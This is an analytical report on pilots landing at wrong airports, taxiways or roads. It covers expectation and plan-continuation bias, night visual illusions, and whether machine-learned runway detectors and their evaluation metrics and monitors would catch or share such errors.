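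On August 12, 2025, an Air Algérie Boeing 737 bound for Toulouse-Blagnac approached Francazal, another airport in the Toulouse area, until air traffic control told the crew to go around. AeroInside's *Algerie B738 at Toulouse on Aug 12th 2025, approached the wrong airport* (2025) gives Francazal's runway length as 1,800 metres, about half that of Blagnac's runway 32L. Francazal's runway is numbered 11/29, so its heading differs from 32L's by roughly 30 degrees, which suggests that close alignment isn't necessary for the mistake, though it evidently makes it easier.

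In the most recent case, on September 12, 2026, a VistaJet Cessna business jet landed at RAF Fairford, an English base hosting American bombers, instead of Cotswold Airport at Kemble, 11 miles to the west. A pilot had confused these two airports before. Greet (2026), in *Security Alert at RAF Fairford After Civilian Jet Mistakenly Lands*, reports that security staff kept the aircraft at Fairford for about three hours but gives no cause for the mistake.

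The pilot in the earlier Fairford case attributed his mistake to a change in his routine. In April 2016 he landed a light aircraft at Fairford while flying to Kemble, an airfield he knew well. He normally changed radio frequency over Fairford before continuing to Kemble, but that day he changed it over Faringdon. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2016), records that Fairford then appeared at about the bearing and distance at which he was used to seeing Kemble from Fairford.

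### A correct detection in the wrong place

A learned runway detector that put a box around Jabara's runway would have correctly found a runway, and average precision would not count the box as an error even if the crew meant to land at another airport. Training the detector to ignore Jabara would be a mistake, because it must detect the same runway for every aircraft that intends to land there.

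As with parallel runways at one airport, the error would arise when the system used that box to calculate a position. But runways at different airports may also differ greatly in size. If a system programmed for Branson's 150-foot-wide runway used an image of Downtown Airport's 100-foot-wide one, the difference in width alone would make the aircraft seem about one and a half times as far away and as high as it was. An aircraft 400 feet above the ground would seem to be at about 600 feet. A system programmed for Rapid City's runway would make the opposite error at Ellsworth, where the runway is twice as wide, and the aircraft would seem closer and lower than it was.

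The mistake might show up in the calculation, because the two Branson runways differ more in length than in width, so no single change of scale would make all four corners fit. The reliability of this check depends on how accurately the system can locate the far end of the runway, which is small in the image until late in the approach.

Comparing the aircraft's satellite position with the destination's location would be much simpler. In the three NTSB cases, the airports were 6 to 8 nautical miles apart, so even a rough position fix could distinguish them, whereas parallel runways may be separated by only a few hundred feet. The three crews had this information and stopped using it, but a computer could repeat the comparison throughout the approach. The check would also work at a place like Ndola, where the new airport might be missing from the database, because the computer only has to detect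 that the aircraft isn't at its destination. A camera system designed to work without satellite navigation would need another independent source of position.

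## How do expectation and darkness mislead pilots?

The crews who landed at the wrong airports had displays that showed the correct airport, and the Air Canada pilots at San Francisco remembered green lights on the surface they took for a runway. Investigators usually attribute such errors to a bias in how people handle evidence. Three terms for this bias are in common use, and they overlap, but each describes a different mistake.

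Expectation bias affects how a person interprets a cue. A pilot who expects a runway may see dim blue lights as white, or notice that they are blue and give the colour too little weight. Confirmation bias affects which cues a person looks for. The NTSB defines it as mainly seeking evidence for what one already believes and putting less effort into finding evidence against it. In its San Francisco report, the board uses "expectation bias" to cover both.

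Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with the original plan after conditions have changed. A crew can fall into it without misperceiving anything. Berman and Dismukes (2006), in *Pressing the Approach*, give the example of Flight 1420 to Little Rock, whose pilots knew from the start that thunderstorms could affect their approach and continued towards the airport.

The Air Canada crew asked the controller about the lights 20 seconds before they advanced the throttles. Continuing the approach in that time was plan continuation bias if they doubted the surface was their runway, and expectation bias if they still believed it was. The first officer said that something had seemed wrong when he looked up but he couldn't resolve it, so his account doesn't fit neatly into either category.

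### When should a pilot stop believing?

A strong expectation isn't a bias in itself. Nearly every time a pilot turns towards the right-hand strip of a lit pair, it really is the right-hand runway, so one odd light shouldn't overturn the belief. Probability theory gives a rule for how far each cue should move it:

$$\text{odds after the cue}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{runway})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{taxiway})}$$

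The fraction is the likelihood ratio: how often the cue would appear if the strip were the runway, divided by how often it would appear if the strip were a taxiway. A ratio above 1 supports the runway, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the right-hand strip is the runway. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Cue | Chance if runway | Chance if taxiway | Likelihood ratio | Odds in favour of runway |
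|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1,000 to 1 |
| Straight row of lights | 90% | 45% | 2 | 2,000 to 1 |
| Lights across the surface | 2% | 20% | 1/10 | 200 to 1 |
| No touchdown lights, after a deliberate check | 5% | 100% | 1/20 | 10 to 1 |
| Green centreline lights | 0.5% | 50% | 1/100 | 1 to 10 |

The three contrary cues together should reverse the pilot's belief that this is the runway, but no single one should. Even the green lights alone would leave the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of the runway.

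A pilot should go around well before that point, because landing on a taxiway is much worse than an unnecessary go-around. If it is 500 times as bad, the pilot should go around once the odds that the surface is the runway fall below about 500 to 1. In the table, the lights across the surface are enough to bring the odds below that threshold.

Now suppose the pilot gives each contrary cue only half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of each ratio below 1. The three contrary cues should divide the odds by 20,000, but for this pilot they divide them by only about 141. The odds end at 14 to 1 in favour of the runway, so the pilot is 93 percent sure when the evidence, properly weighted, justifies only 9 percent.

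In two million approaches to the runway, this exact set of cues would turn up 9 times by chance, and in 2,000 approaches to the taxiway it would turn up 90 times. A pilot who weighed the cues correctly would abandon all 99 approaches, 9 of them needlessly. A pilot who discounted the cues and landed whenever the runway seemed more likely would continue all 99 and land on the taxiway 90 times.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent. A queue of airliners produces wingtip lights, beacons and a straight line together, so a pilot who treats these as three separate signs of a runway counts the same evidence three times.

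A pilot's initial confidence matters as much as how the pilot weighs the cues. A pilot who knows that the left runway is closed should be much less sure that the right-hand of two lit strips is the runway. If the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of the runway, the lights across the surface and the missing touchdown lights bring them to 1 to 5, even before anyone notices a green light. If they start at 100,000 to 1, they are still 10 to 1 in favour after all three contrary cues, even for a pilot who weighs every cue perfectly. Continuing towards a taxiway therefore doesn't by itself prove that a crew discounted any cues, because they may have been too sure at the start.

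### Why a missing light is harder to notice

Pilots can notice an unexpected light without looking for it, but to notice a missing one they have to remember which lights the runway should have and look where each should be. They also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as controllers leaving the approach lights off because the weather is clear.

Under the odds rule, missing touchdown lights are strong evidence of a taxiway only if the pilot looked for them. In the table, their ratio was 1/20 because the pilot checked. Suppose instead that the pilot has only a one-in-ten chance of looking at the right place. The chance of not seeing the lights is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, on a real runway and 100 percent on a taxiway. The ratio is about 0.9, which is almost no evidence. A pilot who merely hasn't noticed any touchdown lights is right not to change a belief because of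 it, but was wrong not to check for them.

People often fail to notice things in plain view. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such failures, describes an experiment by Simons and Schlosser in which police officers carried out a simulated traffic stop with a gun visible on the dashboard. About 58 percent of the trainees and 33 percent of the experienced officers didn't notice the gun. According to *Some See It, Some Don't*, a study of who is prone to such lapses, pilots who concentrate on information projected onto the windshield during a landing sometimes overlook other aircraft on the runway. These findings make it less surprising that neither Air Canada pilot recalled seeing an airliner on the taxiway.

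### Experiments that set the expectation in advance

Investigators have to infer what a crew expected, but an experiment can create an expectation and then contradict it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2020) did this with 20 people in a flight simulator in *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots*. The attitude indicator tilts a line representing the horizon to show how far the aircraft is banked. Beginners sometimes mistake this line for the aircraft's wings and roll the wrong way.

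Each participant flew through mountains using only the outside view. Partway through a turn the view went black, and two seconds later the attitude indicator appeared. The participant had to trust the indicator and level the wings immediately. In 18 of the 22 runs the indicator matched the turn they had just been flying. In two it showed level flight, and in two a bank in the opposite direction. In a separate session the participants read the indicator without flying first, so they had no expectation of what it would show.

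| What the instrument showed | Runs with a roll the wrong way |
|---|---|
| A bank, with no flying beforehand | 6.7% |
| The bank the participant had been flying | 7.3% |
| Level flight | 30% |
| The opposite bank | 75% |

The errors in level flight suggest that some participants acted before they had properly read the instrument. But haste alone would probably have caused about as many errors with the opposite bank as in level flight, and there were two and a half times as many. Landman and colleagues conclude that participants misread the instrument in many of those runs, because the expected bank matched the tilt of the horizon line. Correct responses to the opposite bank also took longer, with a median of 0.64 seconds compared with 0.48 when participants had no expectation.

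Afterwards, 18 of the 20 said they had noticed that the instrument sometimes disagreed with the turn. Yet their error rate with the opposite bank was 80 percent the first time and 65 percent the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing that a surprise was possible did little to prevent errors, at least when they had to react at once.

This is good evidence that expectation can change what people perceive, but we can't use it to estimate an error rate for airline crews. The participants weren't pilots, the instrument is known to be ambiguous, and they had to react in a fraction of a second, whereas a crew on final approach has a minute or more. Pilots in earlier simulator studies also rolled the wrong way, in 3.9 to 8.7 percent of trials, but the experimenters had tried to prevent any expectation.

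There is some evidence of confirmation bias in pilots. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports an experiment in which pilots considered which information would help with decisions such as whether it was safe to land. Evidence against landing should have been more useful, because a single serious hazard outweighs any number of reassuring signs, but the pilots were just as likely to rely on the reassuring signs. This is a mild form of the bias, since they didn't prefer supporting evidence, but it would be enough for a pilot to leave a localizer unchecked.

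The evidence on plan continuation comes mostly from accidents. SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias* cites a NASA review of 37 accidents in which almost 75 percent of the tactical decision errors involved a decision to continue. That figure doesn't measure the risk of continuing, because nobody counted the flights that continued in similar conditions and landed safely.

### Illusions of height and distance

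The best-studied night illusions make pilots misjudge their height. These illusions mostly explain why aircraft hit the ground short of the correct runway, and are less relevant to why pilots choose the wrong one.

In a black-hole approach, the runway lights are the only thing visible, with dark land or water around them and no horizon. Pilots tend to think they are higher than they are, and so descend too low. The runway's shape can make this error better or worse. A runway looks taller in the windscreen if it is longer or if the aircraft is higher, so a pilot can mistake one for the other. By simple geometry, a 12,000-foot runway seen from five nautical miles on a slope of about 2.2 degrees looks as tall as an 8,000-foot runway seen from the same distance on the 3-degree slope a pilot may be used to.

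Experiments suggest that a runway's dimensions can affect how low pilots fly at night. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Perceptual Mechanisms in the Black Hole Illusion*, had 19 pilots each fly 27 simulated night approaches to runways of 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 feet, without glidepath or approach lights. The pilots flew lower when the runway was longer. Gibb, Schvaneveldt and Gray (2008), in *Visual misperception in aviation*, tested 20 pilots and found that a long, narrow runway produced the sagging flight path typical of black-hole accidents. However, Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which runway length made no difference.

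Researchers also disagree about how much the empty surroundings matter. Gibb and colleagues scattered objects over the dark terrain and the pilots flew no better, but other experimenters found that a more detailed scene led to higher approaches. Lintern and Koonce suggest that darkness keeps pilots from noticing they are low, rather than causing them to fly low. Robinson and colleagues list nine earlier explanations of the illusion and add their own, in which pilots imagine a horizon from the converging edges of the runway and misplace it.

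The runway-width illusion depends on what the pilot has seen recently. Mertens and Lewis (1981), in *Effect of different runway size on pilot performance during simulated night landing*, had three pilots practise on a runway 75, 150 or 300 feet wide and then fly approaches to runways of five widths. The pilots flew lower approaches to runways narrower than the one they had practised on, and higher approaches to wider ones. Twenty practice approaches were enough to produce the effect, which could change the approach angle by a degree or more in the last mile. One nautical mile from the touchdown point, a slope of 2 degrees instead of 3 puts an aircraft at about 210 feet instead of 320.

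Three pilots is a very small sample, though all three showed the practice effect. In a second experiment, 40 pilots controlled the slope of a model runway as it moved towards them, and again produced lower approaches to narrower and longer runways. Telling half of them the runway's size before each approach made no difference.

More lights and more experience don't reliably help either. Mertens and Lewis (1982) found in *Effects of approach lighting and variation in visible runway length on perception* that approach lights didn't prevent the illusions caused by runway size, and in the 2008 experiment by Gibb and colleagues, a common type of approach lighting induced low approaches. Mertens (1978) found in *Comparison of the visual perception of a runway model* that pilots were no more sensitive than nonpilots to relative motion, one of the cues to the slope of an approach. Novices flew steadier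 approaches than experienced pilots in the 2008 experiment, and Gibb and colleagues suggest that the experienced pilots were moving about to find better cues.

### Which surface is it?

Darkness can also hide the features that distinguish a runway from the strip beside it. The eye uses receptors called cones for daylight and colour, and others called rods for dim light. Vision becomes less sharp as the light fades, especially at the centre of gaze, which is packed with cones. In the dimmest light, the eye sees nothing at the centre of gaze, according to a paper by Bedell in a collection from the US National Academies. Airport lights are much brighter than that at close range, but a distant or dimmed light may be too faint for its colour to be obvious.

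Bright lights can also undo a pilot's adaptation to darkness, which takes about 30 minutes to complete. The Flight Safety Foundation cites an FAA finding that vision problems from bright lights at night contributed to 58 mishaps between 1978 and 2005.

Darkness hides the surroundings that help a pilot identify the right runway, which is a different problem from the one in a black-hole approach. By day, a pilot can see grass, a terminal and the whole width of each strip, and can work out which one is which. At night, the pilot may see only a few rows of lights, and a single row shows a direction but no width. Two runways, or a runway and a taxiway, can then look much the same.

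There is much less experimental evidence for these effects than for the height illusions. In the runway experiments above, the pilots had only one runway to fly to, and the researchers measured how high they flew. An experiment on runway identification would need two or more lit strips, and would record which one each pilot chose and how far away the pilot was at the time.

### Is "expectation bias" only a label?

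The obvious objection is that investigators can apply the term to almost any crew who made a mistake. They know that the surface was a taxiway, so every green light looks to them like a warning the crew ignored. They then blame an expectation, often with little evidence for it except that the crew ignored the lights. Nobody would have looked for a bias if the same crew had gone around a mile earlier.

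In their study of 19 accidents, Berman and Dismukes try to avoid hindsight by asking what the crew knew at each moment. They conclude that almost any experienced pilot in the same position, with the same knowledge, would have been vulnerable to similar errors. This approach is fairer to the crews, but the conclusion is still based on flights that ended in accidents. Pilots who are vulnerable to an error are also far from certain to make it, as the nine safe landings at San Francisco that night show.

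The theory that expectation misleads pilots predicts more errors when the airport differs from its usual state, as after a closure or a late change of runway. It also predicts which mistake pilots will make. If a crew expects two lit runways and sees only one, the theory predicts that they will mistake the next lit strip for the other runway. The Air Canada captain made this mistake, and the Delta first officer, whose flight landed safely, had considered the same wrong arrangement.

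Late runway changes are weaker evidence for the expectation theory than they first seem. If the Delta crew at Atlanta had still been expecting runway 27L, they should have erred to the left of 27R, but they landed to the right of it. Alaska Airlines flight 27 at Seattle is more ambiguous, because the taxiway lay between the runway the crew had prepared for and the one they accepted. In both cases, the change may have contributed to the error mainly by adding work and leaving the crew without a clear picture of the new runway. Berman and Dismukes found that growing workload was a recurring theme alongside plan continuation, and higher workload would also be expected to cause more errors after a late change.

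The direction of the errors could show whether expectation or workload alone better explains them. If expectation does, pilots should line up more often with the strip that matches what they expected before a closure or runway change, whereas errors from workload alone should be spread more evenly. To test this, researchers would need a record of closures and runway changes, including all the uneventful approaches that followed, and would have to make a prediction for each before looking at the flight paths.

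### The image and the observer

The Delta and Air Canada crews at San Francisco faced almost the same scene, so the difference in outcome must have come mostly from the crews and their equipment. But both crews thought the taxiway looked like a runway, and the scene is more likely to explain that.

A camera in the cockpit would also have captured the evenly spaced lights, the dark runway and the row of airliners. It would have captured the glare and reflections at Seattle too, although its exposure would change how they appeared. The memory of two lit runways, 19 hours without sleep and the wish to finish the approach were in the pilots rather than in the scene. The practice effect in the width experiments also came from the pilots, since the same runway looked different to those who had practised on different runways.

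Colour is harder to classify. The green light was still green when it reached the windscreen, so if the pilots didn't register the colour, the failure was in their eyes or minds. A camera could record the colour correctly or overexpose the light and record it as white, so we can't predict from the pilots' failure whether a camera would also fail.

A simulator experiment that varied both the briefing and the lights could separate errors caused by pilots' expectations from errors caused by what they see. Researchers could then use the errors that changed with the scene to identify which visual features are worth showing to a camera system.

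## Do learned runway detectors make the same mistakes?

To answer this, researchers would have to run a detector on pictures of scenes that have misled pilots and count how often it mistakes each kind of surface for a runway. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Researchers could, for example, compare pictures of Seattle's taxiway Tango when it is wet and in low winter sun with pictures of it under an overcast sky. If the detector marked the taxiway as a runway more often in the sun, it would share at least one weakness with the pilots who landed there.

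Developers and regulators have worked together on these systems, but mainly on other questions. Daedalean describes two joint reports with EASA about adapting the approval rules for aircraft software to machine learning. A third project, with the FAA, included flight tests and produced *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). According to an announcement in AVweb (2022), the system identified runways both in and outside its training set. That is evidence about missed runways, but a system could do equally well on that test and still mark a taxiway as a runway on some approaches.

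Airbus has also moved to learned detectors because handwritten rules for finding a runway are too brittle, according to Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*. Its network derives its own features from data. Military Aerospace's *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations* reports that Airbus has since shown an application that gives crews an additional source of position information. Only tests can show whether such a network rejects taxiways. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns design assurance level A, which applies to systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

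The most specific report of a false detection comes from *Methods and Results*, a Carnegie Mellon University team's project page. In the team's tests, VALNet, a network that marks the runway pixel by pixel, also labelled tall, pillar-like structures such as control towers as runway. No crew in the investigated cases made this mistake. The team gave no count of these errors, and they had rebuilt VALNet from its published description without matching its published results, so the fault may lie in their version.

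### What a low score at night means

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested a runway detector in conditions missing from its training images. They used photographs of runways at 27 US airports, taken from an aircraft during landings. The team, which included Airbus employees, trained the detector on 1,000 daytime images from 19 of the airports, then tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from the other eight.

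They then trained more detectors with 10,000 synthetic images of 199 airports from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, half by day and half at night. None of the detectors was trained on real night images.

| Training images | AP by day | AP at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
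| As above, with a penalty for representing real and synthetic runways differently | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained only on real images scored about three-quarters lower at night. The other four scored within two points of one another at night, too close to rank on 200 images from eight airports.

The synthetic night scenes may not account for all of the improvement, because the synthetic set also added 180 airports and ten times as many pictures. Chigot and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic images without night scenes, but reported only those detectors' daytime scores. Testing them on night images would show how much of the gain came from the night scenes and how much from the greater variety.

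For the comparison with pilots, the main difficulty is that AP doesn't show which errors caused the drop. Suppose three invented detectors each process 100 night images, with one runway in each:

| Main fault | Runways boxed | Taxiway boxes | Fit of runway boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses runways | 40 | 0 | Exact | 40 |
| Boxes taxiways | 100 | 150 | Exact | 40 |
| Draws loose boxes | 100 | 0 | Overlap between 0.65 and 0.70 | 40 |

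The first detector has perfect precision up to a recall of 40 percent, beyond which it finds no more runways. The second has 100 correct boxes among 250, and if correct and incorrect boxes are evenly mixed when ranked by confidence, its precision is 40 percent at every recall. The third detector's boxes don't overlap the labels closely enough. Chigot and colleagues averaged AP over ten required degrees of overlap, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and these boxes meet four of them.

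Only the second detector makes the same kind of mistake as the Air Canada crew. A score of 15.2 could come from any of the three faults or from a mixture. Some of the loss may also come from inaccurate labels, because the team labelled the real images automatically from GPS positions, which can misplace the labels slightly.

Chigot and colleagues print one night image with their results. The detector trained on real images misses the runway, drawing no box, while the others box it correctly. The researchers chose the image as typical of the night images, and it may not be typical of the errors. If most of the errors were misses like this one, the detector's trouble at night would have little in common with landing on a taxiway.

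### How earlier tests left taxiways out

The first LARD dataset could not be used to test how a detector handles two runways. Ducoffe and colleagues allowed images to contain a second runway, but according to Bougacha and colleagues, the dataset covered only single-runway airports.

An airport with one runway can also have a parallel taxiway, so some of LARD's images probably contain one. The dataset doesn't label taxiways, so a detector's box around one would be counted with all its other false detections. Running a detector on the existing images and sorting its false detections by hand could therefore answer part of the question.

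LARD 2.0 also has only one class, "runway". One detector produced 80,002 boxes on test images with 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,214 boxes, or 23 percent, matched no labelled runway. Its AP was 97 out of 100 at the loosest overlap threshold, which suggests that most of the surplus boxes had low confidence. These boxes could be duplicates, or they could mark taxiways or real runways that the aircraft was not in a position to land on.

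A study can also miss taxiway errors because of how it defines failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often a runway detector would fail on approach. X-Plane rendered a runway from a chosen distance and descent angle, and the detector either found it or missed it. A statistical model then used the results so far to choose the next distance and angle, to find regions where failures were likely.

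The detector failed on 571 of 999 images, mainly because the search targeted its weak spots. Moss and colleagues weighted the results by how often an aircraft would be at each distance and angle, and got a failure probability of 0.58 percent. At that rate, they would have expected about six failures in 999 images chosen at random from typical approaches.

In this study, a detector failed only if it missed the runway. A detector that boxed both the runway and the taxiway beside it would pass. One that boxed only the taxiway would fail, but the result would look the same as if it had drawn no box. This definition of failure matters in practice because the method helps to support the FAA's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method doesn't require this definition, and the same search could look for taxiway boxes if the simulated airport had a taxiway.

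The later paper *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of error, counting an image as wrong if the detector either misses a runway or makes a false detection. This is a better measure of safety, but it combines two errors that need to be separated for a comparison with pilots.

Even a separate count of false detections would not be a count of wrong surfaces. Dario and colleagues require an overlap of at least 0.7, where overlap is the area that the box and the label share, divided by the total area that they cover. If a box has the right size but lies a fifth of its width to one side, the overlap is

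$$\frac{0.8}{1.2}\approx0.67$$

The detector has found the right runway, yet the box counts as a false detection and the runway counts as missed.

Dario and colleagues also made 33,180 degraded test images by adding fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to LARD pictures. These images are useful for testing whether a detector copes with poor image quality, but they don't reproduce what happened at San Francisco or Seattle, where part of the problem was what lay beside the runway. A dataset's stated conditions also need checking. The team found that only 64 percent of LARD's training images were within the dataset's limits on position and attitude, and removed the rest before training.

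### Can a network learn the difference?

The closest thing to a direct test is *Runway vs. Taxiway* (2025), in which Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into runways and taxiways. The pictures came from cameras on aircraft, including during takeoff, so the markings were much closer than they would be on most of an approach.

The team began with 250 pictures of each kind, reduced to 150 by 150 pixels, and assumed that the network could tell them apart by their markings. It consistently misclassified pictures because the surfaces had similar textures. The team then added more varied pictures, raised the resolution and cropped each picture to the markings. Accuracy on the validation images rose to 99.5 percent, though the network still misclassified some taxiways whose markings were faded or partly hidden.

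The remaining errors resemble the pilots' errors at Seattle, where crews mistook a taxiway for a runway when glare had washed out the paint. This is the best evidence so far that pilots and learned detectors share a weakness, but it is limited. The network chose between two labels for a picture of pavement, whereas a runway detector must search a whole landscape and may detect nothing. The 99.5 percent figure is also probably optimistic, because the team used the validation results to guide each round of changes.

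Ganeriwala and colleagues believe that the network distinguishes the surfaces by whether their lines are yellow or white. That is plausible, but they changed the number of pictures, the resolution and the cropping, and any of these changes could have raised the accuracy. They could check by testing the network on black-and-white copies of the same pictures.

They had earlier tried to adapt a program that finds taxiway lines by colour, but it often labelled the horizon as a runway marking. Although the program is not a learned detector, its error is similar to the one with the control towers, because a pilot would be unlikely to mistake either the horizon or a tower for a runway.

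### Which parts of the picture does a detector use?

A detector that relies on the threshold stripes should reject most taxiways once it is close enough to resolve the stripes, but one that relies on converging edges or the surroundings could accept a wide taxiway.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a method called D-RISE that could help to tell these apart. It hides random parts of a picture, runs the detector again, and measures how closely the new boxes match the original one. After $N$ trials, the importance of a pixel $p$ is roughly

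$$S(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iM_i(p)$$

where $M_i(p)$ is 1 if trial $i$ left the pixel visible and 0 if it hid it, and $w_i$ is the closeness of the match in that trial. A pixel scores highly if the detector tends to find the runway when that pixel is visible. The result is a heat map, and the method should work with almost any detector, because it needs only the detector's output.

Heat maps need checking too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) compares maps for a trained detector with maps for one trained on random labels. If the two sets looked alike, the maps would reveal little about what the detector had learned. The study found that the quality of an explanation depends on both the detector and the method used to produce the map, so one heat map from one method is not enough. A bright patch over the threshold also wouldn't show whether the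 detector was responding to the stripes' colour, their spacing or the end of the pavement.

Runway researchers have barely begun to use these methods. Bougacha and colleagues cite a 2025 study that applied an explanation method called BE-LIME to detectors trained on LARD, but mention no finding about stripes, edges or surroundings. A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could erase the stripes from a runway picture and see whether the detector's box disappears, or paint stripes onto a taxiway picture and see whether a box appears.

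The evidence so far is indirect. Chigot and colleagues point out that a runway keeps its shape at night but changes in texture and colour. The detector trained on real daytime images did far worse in the dark, so it probably wasn't relying on the outline alone. But the outline also changes, from continuous edges to rows of separate lights, which may be why the detector failed.

Another hint comes from LARD 2.0, where a detector trained only on X-Plane pictures did well on X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from every other source. The runway layouts were the same in every source, so the detector must have depended partly on how X-Plane draws runways. This may not hold for all detectors. Chigot and colleagues' detector, trained only on X-Plane daytime images, scored 59.0 on real daytime images, slightly better than the one trained on real images. They suggest that earlier training on everyday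 photographs had prepared it for real pictures.

### Reasons to expect the same errors, and different ones

The best argument that detectors share pilots' errors is that some conditions that mislead pilots remove information from the scene. When sunlight on wet concrete hides the paint, a camera in the same place may not record the paint either, and training cannot restore what is missing from the image. The same applies to runway lights that are off. A detector might still report no runway where a tired crew would commit to the brightest strip, but its output would be based on the same poor evidence.

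This argument is much weaker when the crew could see the evidence but discounted it. The Air Canada pilots, for example, remembered seeing green lights. A detector trained on enough labelled night images could learn that a row of green lights is not a runway, and it would have no memory of earlier landings that might lead it to discount the colour. But it would need a camera that recorded the lights as green, and a training set with night images, which LARD doesn't have.

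Resolution could make a detector worse than a pilot at using colour by day. LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels wide, and its sample scenario gives the camera a 60-degree field of view. Near the centre of such an image, an object of width $W$ at distance $d$ covers about

$$n=\frac{512}{\tan30^\circ}\times\frac{W}{d}\approx887\,\frac{W}{d}$$

pixels. At 6,000 metres, a 200-foot runway is nine pixels wide and a 75-foot taxiway three. A taxiway's yellow centreline, at most 12 inches wide, doesn't fill a single pixel until the camera is about 270 metres away. LARD 2.0's approaches stop 280 metres before the runway. Further out, the yellow blends with the grey around it, and at one nautical mile it supplies only about a seventh of the colour of each pixel it crosses.

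A person with normal eyesight can resolve about one-sixtieth of a degree, so they could make out the same line from roughly a kilometre away. A sharper camera or a longer lens would remove the detector's disadvantage. With a coarse camera, the detector has to rely mainly on shape and brightness until late in the approach, and taxiway Tango looked a lot like a runway in both respects.

Having no briefing both helps and hurts a single-frame detector. It has no built-in expectation of two lit runways, which Air Canada's captain had, but it also has no information that 28L is closed or that the localizer is off to one side.

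A learned detector may have acquired a different kind of bias from its training images. In LARD, the camera faces the runway, and most of the simulated positions cluster around a normal approach. A network trained on such images could learn to treat every image as containing a runway, and draw a box around the best candidate even when the aircraft is lined up with something else. It is unknown whether detectors do this. Researchers could test them on images of approaches to taxiways with the runway out of the frame.

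Pilots and detectors seem most likely to make the same mistake when the picture lacks the evidence that would identify a runway, and least likely to when the crew had that evidence and explained it away. Detectors will probably also make mistakes that pilots don't, as with the control towers.

### When a wrong box persists

A detector that handles each frame separately can correct a mistake in the next one. Some systems give up that advantage for steadier output. *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation* (Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) uses a tracker called LoRAT, which starts with a box around an object and looks for the same object in later frames, instead of searching for the runway afresh each time. If the first box is around a taxiway, a good tracker will keep following the taxiway.

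A system that adds up evidence over time could also become overconfident. Suppose each frame, taken alone, would double the odds that the surface is a runway rather than a taxiway, and the camera takes ten frames a second. If the system treats the frames as independent, the odds grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, in one second. But the frames are nearly identical, so together they should raise the odds by not much more than a factor of two. By the time the green lights or the missing stripes become visible, the odds may be too high for that evidence to reverse.

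The result would look like a crew failing to revise a belief, but it would come from an arithmetic error rather than a memory of two lit runways. There is no evidence yet that a runway tracker has failed this way.

Checking for consistency between frames would not necessarily help. According to Dario and colleagues, some monitors look for boxes that suddenly disappear or change label, but the box around a steadily tracked taxiway would do neither. Checking the located points against the runway's known dimensions is more promising. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a geometric check separated normal predictions from artificial errors that put the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. Such a check might not catch a detector that mistook taxiway Tango for the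 runway beside it, though, because the two were almost the same size.

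## When are roads and other straight features taken for runways?

Pilots have also descended towards public roads that they took for runways, mostly in darkness or poor visibility, when the runway was hard to see and a road lay roughly where they expected the runway to be. The table leaves out emergency landings, where the pilot chooses a road on purpose.

| Airport | Light and weather | Where the road was | Lowest point | What revealed the mistake |
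|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay, Australia, 1989 | Night, rain showers, visibility about 6 km | West of the airport, 33° off the runway's heading | 168 ft | Controller's warning |
| Adelaide, Australia, 2000 | Night, low cloud, poor visibility | South of the airport | 320 ft | No glidepath lights, then an instrument check |
| Jaipur, India, 2016 | Late afternoon, haze, sun ahead | Parallel to the runway, 380 m to its left | 189 ft | Low height and a sight of the real runway |
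| Chandler, Arizona, 2021 | End of twilight | Not given | Hit power lines | Pilot recognised the road |
| Newcastle, England, 2022 | Night | Near the airport | About 300 ft | Pilot and controller noticed the low height |

### What makes a road look like a runway

At Mackay, a Boeing 737 flew along Broadsound Road, part of the Bruce Highway, ready to land. Its crew were looking for runway 14. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the incident, ATSB's *Boeing 737-376, VH-TAZ, Mackay QLD, 14 May 1989*, compares the two surfaces:

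| | Runway 14 | Broadsound Road |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic heading | 147° | 180° |
| Lights | White, along both sides | Street lights on posts, along both sides |
| Spacing of lights | 65 m | About 30 m |
| Length | 1,981 m | About 1,200 m with two rows, then a single row |
| Near end | No comparable pools of light | An all-night service station on each side, brightly lit |
| Glidepath lights | Yes | None |

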